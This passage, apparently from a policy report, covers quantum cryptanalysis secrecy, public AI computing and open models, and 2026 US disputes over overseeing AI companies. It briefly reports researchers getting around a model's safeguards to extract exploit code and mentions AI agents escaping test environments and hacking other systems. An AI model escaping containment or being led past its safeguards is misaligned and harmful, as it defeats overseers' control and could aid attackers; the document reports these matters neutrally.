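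This arrangement gives universities access to expensive hardware, though IBM decides what hardware to build and who can use it. Company laboratories also do basic physics. Google's *How we’re putting one of quantum mechanics’ deepest features to the test* (2026) describes how the company used its processor to study contextuality, which means that the result of a quantum measurement can depend on which other measurements accompany it. Scientists therefore can't treat the result as a fixed value that existed before the measurement.

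### Google's secret circuits

In March 2026 Google described an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and many other systems. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about one-twentieth of the earlier estimate, could break a key in minutes. No such machine exists, but people who run vulnerable systems need to know how long they have to replace the encryption.

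Google published the estimate without the circuits, meaning the sequences of quantum operations that carry out the attack. Babbush and Neven explain in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026) that the company consulted the US government and did not want to give attackers a guide. It instead offered a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a claim without revealing the information behind it.

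Google wrote a program that took a secret circuit, tested it on 9,024 random inputs, and counted its qubits and operations. Google then published a certificate showing that the program had run on some circuit that passed the tests and stayed within the stated limits. Anyone could check the certificate without being able to work out the circuit from it.

Two weeks later the security firm Trail of Bits forged a better certificate. The firm's *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that one bug let its researchers disguise the most demanding operations so that the program carried them out without counting them. Another bug let them erase qubits in a way that is impossible on a real quantum computer. Their certificate was for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and none of these demanding operations.

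Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims were unaffected. But the certificate had shown only that Google's program accepted a circuit, so it was only as trustworthy as the program. The Riemann proof did not depend on any single program in this way.

The secret lasted 63 days, until André Schrottenloher, of the French public research institute Inria, published his own circuits and code at the start of June. For the step that the full attack repeats 28 times, his smallest circuit used 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million resource-intensive operations, compared with 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million such operations for Google's. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Craig Gidney, who had designed Google's circuits, congratulated Schrottenloher and wrote that "we should just publish openly."

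Gidney gave good reasons. Google had already published the main technique in October 2025, in a paper on a different problem. Experts also knew from the announcement that a better circuit existed, which made the search more attractive and more likely to succeed.

The delay did little to help defenders either. Security researchers often keep a flaw secret while a company prepares a fix, but Google's own schedule for replacing vulnerable encryption runs until 2029, so two months made almost no difference. Until Schrottenloher published, nobody outside Google could study the circuits to see whether further improvements were likely, which defenders need to know.

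This is only one case, and it was unusually favorable to openness because the main idea was already public. A secret that depends on an unpublished idea could last longer. Still, outsiders took only months to match both these circuits and AlphaFold 3, even though Google had withheld the circuits for safety and the AlphaFold code mainly for commercial reasons. A company that announces exactly what it has achieved is unlikely to keep the method to itself for long.

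### Will a company build the first useful machine?

Outside China, companies have most of the large machines and nearly all the detailed plans for bigger ones. All 15 active participants in DARPA's program are companies. IBM (2026) expects to deliver the first error-corrected system in 2029, and Quantinuum (2025) has scheduled one for the same year. These companies need customers and investors, which gives them reasons to be optimistic in public. But DARPA has examined many of their plans in private and also thinks at least one will probably succeed by 2033.

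The remaining work also suits companies. It involves making large numbers of nearly identical parts and getting chips, lasers, refrigerators and software to work together for days at a time. A doctoral student can't finish much of this in a five-year project, and it produces few papers. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, the work has reached the stage that suits a company.

The first argument against this is financial. Alibaba and Baidu left quantum computing once AI looked like a better investment, and AI has become far more profitable since. If error correction takes ten years longer than planned, Google could make the same choice, and smaller companies could run out of money. Governments can wait longer. China's public laboratories don't need to make a profit, so if Western companies lose interest, those laboratories could be first even if they progress more slowly.

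Factories may not be the main obstacle. A new code or a better type of qubit could make today's designs obsolete, and a university might well discover it. But building a large machine based on the discovery would still require manufacturing, so the university would probably license the discovery to a company or start one, as Monroe and many others did.

A company is therefore most likely to build the first useful quantum computer outside China, though probably with a good deal of public money. The first customer may be a government, because a machine that breaks encryption is worth more to an intelligence agency than to almost any business. If the first useful quantum computer is such a machine, the public may not learn about it for years, because the agency would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

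## Public computing and publicly built language models

Public laboratories in China build quantum computers about as large as Google's. In AI, governments also own some very large computers, and a few universities and nonprofits have trained language models, but the best of these are well behind the leading companies' models. A lack of computing power can be only part of the reason, because DeepSeek trained a much stronger model with less computing power than Swiss researchers used for theirs.

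### Who provides public computing

A government usually buys a supercomputer from a company, and researchers then apply for time on it, measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one AI chip for one hour.

| Program | Money | Main hardware | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | $35 million over five years to run it; other budgets pay for machines | About 1,360 chips of the H100 class in January 2026, plus older ones | American researchers and teachers, some companies |
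| US Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion in federal commitments | Supercomputers at the national laboratories | Mainly teams that the government selects |
| EU AI factories | About €10 billion for 2021–2027 | 19 sites, the largest with about 24,000 chips | Researchers, startups and small companies |
| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion planned | Up to five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Not settled |
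| UK AI Research Resource | £225 million for the largest machine | 5,448 chips in Bristol and a smaller machine in Cambridge | British researchers and small companies |

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024, led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). A federal task force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that in September 2026 NSF gave $35 million to supercomputer centers in San Diego and Texas to turn the pilot into a permanent service. The money pays for a website, training and coordination, not for chips. By September 2026, the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators.

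The hardware total in the table is the sum of five systems listed in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026). By comparison, xAI had 100,000 H100s at a single site in 2024. Applicants to NAIRR write a proposal of up to three pages, which at least two reviewers read, and must make their results openly available.

Companies supply part of the resource too. In January 2026 Microsoft and Voltage Park offered cloud computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered access to their models. NSF had announced that Voltage Park would give one million H100 hours, worth about $2.5 million at the rental price used earlier. The offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google's cloud business were paused that month. Company representatives also sit on the committee that matches projects to machines, but researchers who want only government computers can ask that companies not see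 their proposals.

NSF is also paying for larger machines. It set aside $457 million to build a national computing facility in Texas, according to the Austin Journal's *Texas Advanced Computing Center named nation’s Leadership-Class Computing Facility by NSF*. The facility's new computer, Horizon, has 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Some NAIRR projects can use it, and American companies can apply if they publish their results. In August 2026 NSF announced another $100 million for state and regional computing hubs.

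### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to double scientific productivity within a decade by using AI (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). The department is connecting its supercomputers, laboratories and data in one platform, and more than 15 agencies are contributing. The projects range from childhood cancer to parts for nuclear weapons (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026).

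Only a small part of the $5 billion is for the mission's own research awards. According to the American Institute of Physics, the Department of Energy was providing just over $250 million for these awards in July 2026, while the Defense Department said it was on track to commit more than $1.5 billion. The Department of Energy had selected 297 projects by October.

It is also unclear how much of this money is new. In April, Liu (2026) reported in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the agencies leading the work were facing large budget cuts. In November, the program's head, Darío Gil, rejected reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis. If those reports are right, Genesis partly changes which science the government pays for, and the $5 billion overstates the increase in funding.

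Companies are involved at every level. Large teams that applied for one $293 million round of funding had to include a private partner, and the first 278 awards involved more companies than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). By October, 11 companies had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. If the companies valued the credits at customer prices, the pledges cost them less than $2.4 billion. Scientists who use the credits also learn to use the donors' products.

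Government supercomputers can be partly private. Lux opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in November 2026. It is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal with AMD, and it ranked 14th in the world on its debut, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). When the Energy Department announced the deal in 2025, an official said that companies would provide the capital and the machines, the department would host them, and both sides would share the computing time. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will supply two more supercomputers, which will run on Nvidia chips, to the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026).

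The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the executive order did not specify who could use the platform or whether it would serve science broadly or mainly national security. Genesis is not mainly an attempt to build a frontier model. According to Zhang (2025), its first awards included $30 million for a group led by Argonne National Laboratory to develop AI models for several sciences. That is about a sixth of the cost of one training run the size of Grok-3's.

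### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI factories each combine a supercomputer with staff who help people use it. The largest machine is JUPITER in Germany, which opened in September 2025. Startups and small companies can use the factories for free, and can get up to 50,000 GPU-hours, worth about $125,000, through a simplified application. That is enough to adapt an existing model but far too little to train a large one.

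The gigafactories are meant to close this gap. The European Commission proposed them in February 2025 and had received 76 expressions of interest by June. Private investors would provide most of the money, so the facilities would be only partly public. The EU's member governments approved the necessary legal change in January 2026.

Britain opened its largest AI computer, Isambard-AI, in July 2025 and plans to increase its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Like JUPITER, Isambard-AI uses Nvidia chips. Mujtaba (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Floods Europe With 35 Supercomputers Spanning 23 Countries* that Nvidia is supplying 35 new supercomputers in 23 European countries. European governments want to depend less on American technology, but so far they are mostly buying American chips instead of renting them, which does give them control over who uses the machines.

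### BLOOM, Apertus and OLMo

Three projects show what people outside the large companies have built with this kind of budget.

| Model | Builder | Parameters | Operations in training | What it released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (July 2022) | Over 1,000 researchers, coordinated by Hugging Face | 176 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | Weights, code, part of the data |
| Apertus (September 2025) | Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center | 70 billion | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | Weights, code, tools to rebuild the data |
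| OLMo 3 (November 2025) | Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit | 32 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Weights, code, data |

Volunteers in more than 70 countries built BLOOM, a language model that could write in 46 languages. Hugging Face coordinated the work, and the French state provided computing time worth about €3 million on a supercomputer near Paris. BLOOM was about the same size as GPT-3, which was then two years old, but generally did worse in English. PaLM, then Google's best model, had used about six times as much compute as BLOOM.

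BLOOM was out of date within a year, but the project left a detailed public record. Its researchers measured the carbon emissions of the final training run at about 25 tonnes.

Apertus's builders wanted a model that Swiss companies and public offices could trust, so they excluded material from websites that had asked AI developers not to use it. They also trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which about 60,000 people speak. On general language tests, it was roughly level with a Meta model from July 2024. It was far behind OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month before Apertus, especially in mathematics and programming.

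The Allen Institute, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up, has gone furthest in publishing how it builds its models. For OLMo 3, it released the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. It estimated that the work took 56 days on 1,024 H100s and would cost $2.75 million at $2 an hour per H100.

The leading company model that week, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 92% on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, while OLMo 3's reasoning version scored about 58%. OLMo 3 did much better against companies' open models of its size, coming close to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on several tests.

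The institute isn't a state body, and Allen's fortune paid for most of its early work. In August 2025 NSF and Nvidia promised it $152 million, about half from each, to build open models for science. A government, a charity and a company are therefore all paying for models that none of them will keep private.

### How many months behind?

A rough calculation shows how far compute alone would hold a public project back. Suppose the project finishes training in December 2026. If leading models' compute has kept doubling every six months since Grok-3 passed 10²⁶ operations in February 2025, the largest runs 22 months later use

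10²⁶ × 2^(22/6) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations.

A project with *C* operations then has as much compute as the leaders had

6 × log₂(1.3 × 10²⁷ / C) months earlier.

The largest grant on Horizon is 500,000 node-hours, according to TACC's *LCCF Allocations*. Each node has two Blackwell chips, so the grant is a million GPU-hours. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the grant provides 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1/350 of the leading run. The leaders passed that level between eight and nine doublings ago, or about 51 months ago.

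The 51-month lag is in compute. A public project would lag less in results, because it could use the many better methods that have become public in that time. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. Combined with the growth in compute, that is like doubling the leaders' compute every 3.4 months. A project that knew every current method would still be 8.5 doublings behind in compute, so its results would be about 29 months behind (8.5 × 3.4).

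| Public budget | Operations | Months behind in compute | Months behind in results, with current methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Horizon grant | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 51 | 29 |
| NAIRR's 1,360 H100-class chips for six months | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 43 | 25 |
| All of Isambard-AI for six months | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 31 | 18 |
| All of Horizon for six months | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 26 | 15 |
| All of JUPITER for six months | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 18 | 11 |

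Every row except the Horizon grant assumes that everyone else gives up the machine for half a year, which no public center is likely to allow. The last column is also too optimistic for a project without access to the companies' unpublished methods. If the project's methods were a year old, it would be about five months further behind in every row. The whole table also depends on the six-month doubling, which may not have continued through 2026.

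Still, governments could buy enough chips. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced that Nvidia and Oracle would build Solstice, a computer with 100,000 Blackwell chips, at Argonne. Using the whole machine for six months would provide about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, more than the leading training run in this calculation. A European gigafactory of that size could do the same. Reserving such a machine for a single model would be a harder decision than buying it.

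DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is a useful check on the calculation. Its training used 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than the largest Horizon grant provides. The formula would put it 27 months behind in compute and 16 months behind in results, but it was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

Apertus used twice as much compute as DeepSeek's V3, came out eight months later and was much weaker. Some of the difference comes from the Apertus team's choices about languages and data, which they made for good reasons. V3 also saved compute by using only some of its parameters at a time, while Apertus uses all of them. But DeepSeek also had a permanent team that had built several models in quick succession. A university project that brings people together for one model, and then loses some of them to companies, will find it hard to develop the same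 skill.

### China's public laboratories

China is a likely place to find strong public builders, since the state directs much of the country's science and leads its quantum research. It has at least two large public AI laboratories. The Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government helped found the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in 2018, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory followed in 2020 with that city's support.

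BAAI was ahead of Chinese companies for a time. In June 2021 it presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. The comparison overstates Wu Dao's advantage, because the model used only some of its parameters at once. About a hundred scientists worked on it under Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University.

Many of these people went on to work in companies. Tang had already helped start Zhipu, which grew out of his university laboratory and became one of China's main model builders. Yang Zhilin, a former student of Tang's who had worked on Wu Dao, founded Moonshot in 2023. BAAI now concentrates on software tools, robotics, evaluation and models that help computers search text. Its leaders say its role is to do what universities can't do and companies don't want to.

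The public laboratory in Shanghai still trains large models, but it relies on companies' work. It built Intern-S1, a 2025 model for scientists, by training Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3 on another five trillion tokens, about half of them scientific. This saved most of the cost of training a model from scratch. Adapting a company's model for science also reverses the roles in the usual account of basic research, in which companies adapt what public laboratories discover.

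| Builder | Main source of money | Role in language models |
|---|---|---|
| BAAI | National and Beijing governments | Early leader, now mostly tools and evaluation |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai government | Scientific models, partly built on Qwen |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund | Among the leading open models |
| Moonshot | Investors, including Alibaba | Among the leading open models |
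| Alibaba | Its own shopping and cloud businesses | Among the leading open models |

State money has also gone to the companies the researchers joined. Several Chinese cities' funds invested in Zhipu, for example. DeepSeek is the clearest exception, because High-Flyer paid for its early models and had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before American export controls began. But DeepSeek's engineers came largely from Chinese public universities, so the state had paid for much of their education.

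The Chinese state therefore has much influence over AI without running the laboratories that build the best models. The contrast with quantum computing is probably due more to money than to policy. A company can sell a language model now, so it can pay researchers more than a public laboratory can. Alibaba's decision to leave quantum computing for AI fits this explanation. If the government wanted a public laboratory to lead in AI, it could probably order companies to give up staff and chips, but it has had little reason to while the companies are doing well.

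### What should public AI be for?

Supporters of public AI disagree about whether it should try to match the companies. In Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders recommend Apertus as an example for other countries because it doesn't try to match them. They want public institutions to build trustworthy models at a sustainable cost. They also put the AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $650 billion for 2026. At that rate, the four companies spend as much as the Genesis Mission's entire $5 billion in less than three days.

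A large country could afford to match the leaders once. At the H100 rental price used earlier, a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations would cost about $2.2 billion, though newer chips should make it cheaper. But if the leaders' compute keeps doubling every six months, they will use four times as much a year later. A government would have to keep increasing its spending or accept that its model would soon be as dated as BLOOM was in 2023.

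Dahan and colleagues give applicants the example of a course in which 150 students each use a chip for 20 hours, or 3,000 GPU-hours in total. Repeating Grok-3's training run would take about 69 million GPU-hours, enough for 23,000 such courses. Public centers also support research with no obvious customer, such as work on Romansh or rare diseases.

Fully open models are also useful for checking other people's claims, even if they are not very capable. In 2025 researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute trained language models on mathematics while giving them rewards at random. One of Alibaba's Qwen models still improved by about 21 percentage points on a standard test, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. OLMo did not show a similar gain. Many papers had tested new training methods only on Qwen, so some of their reported improvements may have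 come from Qwen's earlier training rather than the new methods. Other researchers suspected that Qwen had seen the test questions, but they couldn't search its training data, whereas anyone can search OLMo's.

This is a good return on a few million dollars, and it doesn't require a frontier model. The case for matching the companies is stronger for research on abilities that small models lack. A university can't study how an AI system finds flaws in well-protected computer networks, or proves a famous conjecture, using a model that can do neither. Researchers could use a company's model instead, but the company can change the terms or withdraw it, as the paused offers at NAIRR show. A public frontier model would stay available for them to study.

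Most public computing is probably still best used to support many projects, along with a few fully open models of moderate size. Judging by DeepSeek's results, a stable team could make those models considerably better without much more hardware. A public frontier model makes sense only if a government is willing to pay for each successor as well, and advocates of a "CERN for AI" usually assume that it would. Even then, studying the public model would reveal little about the specific risks of a company's systems. To examine those risks, a government needs access to the company's models, including unreleased ones.

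## Public oversight of private AI companies

A government that wants to examine a company's AI model or keep it off the market needs either the company's consent or a law that compels the company to comply. In 2026 the US government relied on both. It also used its leverage as a customer in a dispute over who decides how the military may use a model.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies started using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. The terms for the department's version, Claude Gov, allowed offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans existed only in the contract, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern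 District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws do not address. For example, an agency that can legally buy people's location records could use AI to track millions of people at once. A "lawful uses" clause would permit this tracking, which Anthropic's terms would prohibit.

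The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI for either purpose but objected to a supplier having any say, according to Bond and Brumfiel's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). Jerry McGinn, who studies defense contracting at a Washington think tank, said contractors don't usually set such limits, because the department would then have to negotiate the permitted uses in every contract.

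On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", which allows the government to exclude a company from defense contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

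Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth chose the label and announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The United States had never given an American company this label, according to Kahn's *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (2026). The lost contract was worth only about 1% of the revenue Anthropic reportedly expected that year. The ban on doing business with contractors was much more dangerous, because many of Anthropic's large customers also worked for the military, and investors such as Amazon and Google might have had to sell their shares.

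### OpenAI's contract

Hours after the government labeled Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified systems. Sam Altman had said that morning that he shared Anthropic's limits and that the Pentagon should not threaten companies with the Defense Production Act.

OpenAI accepted the wording "any lawful purpose" but says its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions" such as social credit systems. Kahn finds it unclear how both can be true. The contract may simply restate limits already in American law and military policy, in which case a change in either could weaken them.

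But OpenAI kept some practical means of control that Anthropic lacked. It runs the models in the cloud, can build its own technical safeguards, and has staff with security clearances involved in the work. So it may be better able than Anthropic was to notice or prevent a forbidden use, even if its contract terms are weaker.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had acted under two different laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and she wrote that an appeal to national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also found that the government had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand.

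The evidence for retaliation was strong. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, which it wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The government first argued that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude inside military systems, then largely abandoned that argument. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The department kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after applying the label.

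On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about the other law and upheld the label by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

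Lin's ruling remained in effect, though Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own purchases for now, but under Lin's ruling it cannot forbid contractors to use Claude in unrelated business. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

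Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked. The dispute was about whether it could also punish a supplier for refusing its terms. Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26, about a month after they began, but her final ruling against the punishment took another five months.

### The export ban on Fable and Mythos

On June 2, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary testing system for AI models that are good at hacking. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the head of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

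The order does not authorize the government to require a licence for releasing new models. It ties the government's access to a planned release, so it may not help with a model a company never intends to share. Developers can ask the government to assess a model still in development, but they do not have to.

Anthropic released two new models a week later. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and it went to a small group of organizations that use it to defend computer systems. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's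 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, attackers could still get most of the same help from other models despite the ban.

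Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Even so, it trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing institute, examined the old and new safeguards. The department lifted the ban on June 30, after 18 days.

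### Is using a model an export?

Commerce can privately inform a company that it now needs a licence to export a particular product. The letter to Anthropic was one of these "is informed" notices, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The regulation Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from every country and didn't explain which military uses of Fable or Mythos it was meant to prevent. Commerce also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

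It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under American rules, an engineer in California who gives controlled source code to a foreign colleague counts as exporting it to the colleague's country. But the rule covers only releases of the technology itself, and a person who asks Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

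The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to working out a program's source code from the finished program. Giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program does not count as releasing the source code, even though the code can sometimes be worked out from it. The comparison makes the government's position look weak, though distillation may be much easier in practice than working out source code.

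Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority for Commerce's order plausible but the facts unclear. He has suggested that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled product. This could justify blocking dangerous answers, but Commerce restricted the entire model. Commerce had a stronger case for restricting foreign employees who could handle the weights directly, since access to the weights probably counts as a release. A legal technology company sued over the order on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted it.

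### The delay of GPT-5.6

The government asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit access to GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's strongest model. On June 26, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of customers whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms that the company limited access in response to the request and says such a process should not become "the long-term default".

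CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026). The White House then cleared a general release for July 9, as Holmberg reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). The restricted period lasted 13 days.

OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but the government had just forced a competitor's best models offline, so refusing would have been risky. The arrangement also went further than the June 2 order, which did not require companies to get the government's approval for individual customers.

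Critics quoted in Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) call this an improvised licensing system. They argue that without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials can favor one company over another. This is a serious problem, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could look up the standard its model had to meet. But an informal system is faster. Commerce acted three days after Fable's release, while a new law would have taken at least months.

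The rules have not become much clearer since. The White House finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Writing in October in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) could not tell which models the framework covered or whether companies could still share their models with foreign governments.

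The administration announced another executive order and an industry accord on September 29. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Six companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it doesn't break the law.

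### Public shares in AI companies

Some people want the government to own part of the companies, which would fall well short of full nationalisation. OpenAI has offered the government a 5% stake, and the Trump administration has held talks about taking shares in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% tax that companies would pay in voting stock.

| Proposal | Income for the public | Control over the company |
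|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 5% stake | 5% of dividends and of any rise in value | Almost none |
| The administration's talks | Depends on the size of the stake | None, if the terms resemble those for quantum companies |
| Sanders's 50% stock tax | Half of dividends and of any rise in value | Potentially a great deal |

If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5% government stake would be worth $50 billion. The government could collect that money only through dividends or by selling its shares. As a shareholder, it would have very little influence and could not choose any directors, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints them all.

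To pay Sanders's tax, a company with 100 million shares could issue another 100 million to the government. This would halve existing shareholders' stakes, and the OpenAI Foundation's would fall from 26% to 13%. With half the votes, the government could block any decision that needed a majority, and it would need very little support from other shareholders to pass one. But it could not appoint OpenAI's directors unless the law also overrode the Foundation's special shares.

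Supporters of a public stake argue that the public paid for much of the early research and should share in the profits. Ordinary taxes already give the public some share. If an AI company made a taxable profit of $10 billion, the 21% federal corporate tax would bring in $2.1 billion. A 5% stake would bring in another $395 million, but only if the company paid out all of the remaining $7.9 billion. A stake would be more useful if the company grew enormously without reporting much profit.

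One objection, as with the quantum companies, is that the government would have a financial interest in firms it has to judge. If it had owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic in June 2026, its 18-day ban on Anthropic's best models would have looked like an attempt to protect its investment, even if officials had acted only on security grounds. Owning equal stakes in every company would reduce this problem, but the government would still lose money whenever it delayed a profitable model.

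Sanders's plan would meet much more resistance. Shareholders would lose half their holdings without payment and would probably argue in court that this was an unconstitutional taking of private property, not a tax. Investors might also put less money into new AI companies if they expected the same treatment.

There is also a danger that an administration would use its votes for political purposes. Voting rights give the public control only to the extent that elected officials use them in the public interest. If the government had held half the votes at Anthropic, it could have tried to remove the restrictions on surveillance and weapons from inside the company, where a court would have had much less reason to intervene.

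### Who can inspect the models?

Owning shares in a company doesn't give the government a right to test its models. Several laws and agreements provide some access, and they differ most in how they treat models that a company uses internally but has not released.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models and to evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. It can restrict a model's sale or order a company to withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can publish its findings but must protect trade secrets.

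These are the strongest legal inspection powers any Western government has over AI companies, but they apply mainly to models on the European market. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches that market. This exemption may soon matter a lot, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies. According to The Next Web, some lawyers think the exemption covers these tests.

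California's AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. This gives the state some information about unreleased models, but only what the companies report. The law doesn't give officials the power to test a model or stop its release.

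In California, AI companies publish their own safety plans. The state keeps incident reports and internal risk summaries confidential, though from 2027 it will publish an anonymized overview of incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. A new state office in New York will publish annual reports.

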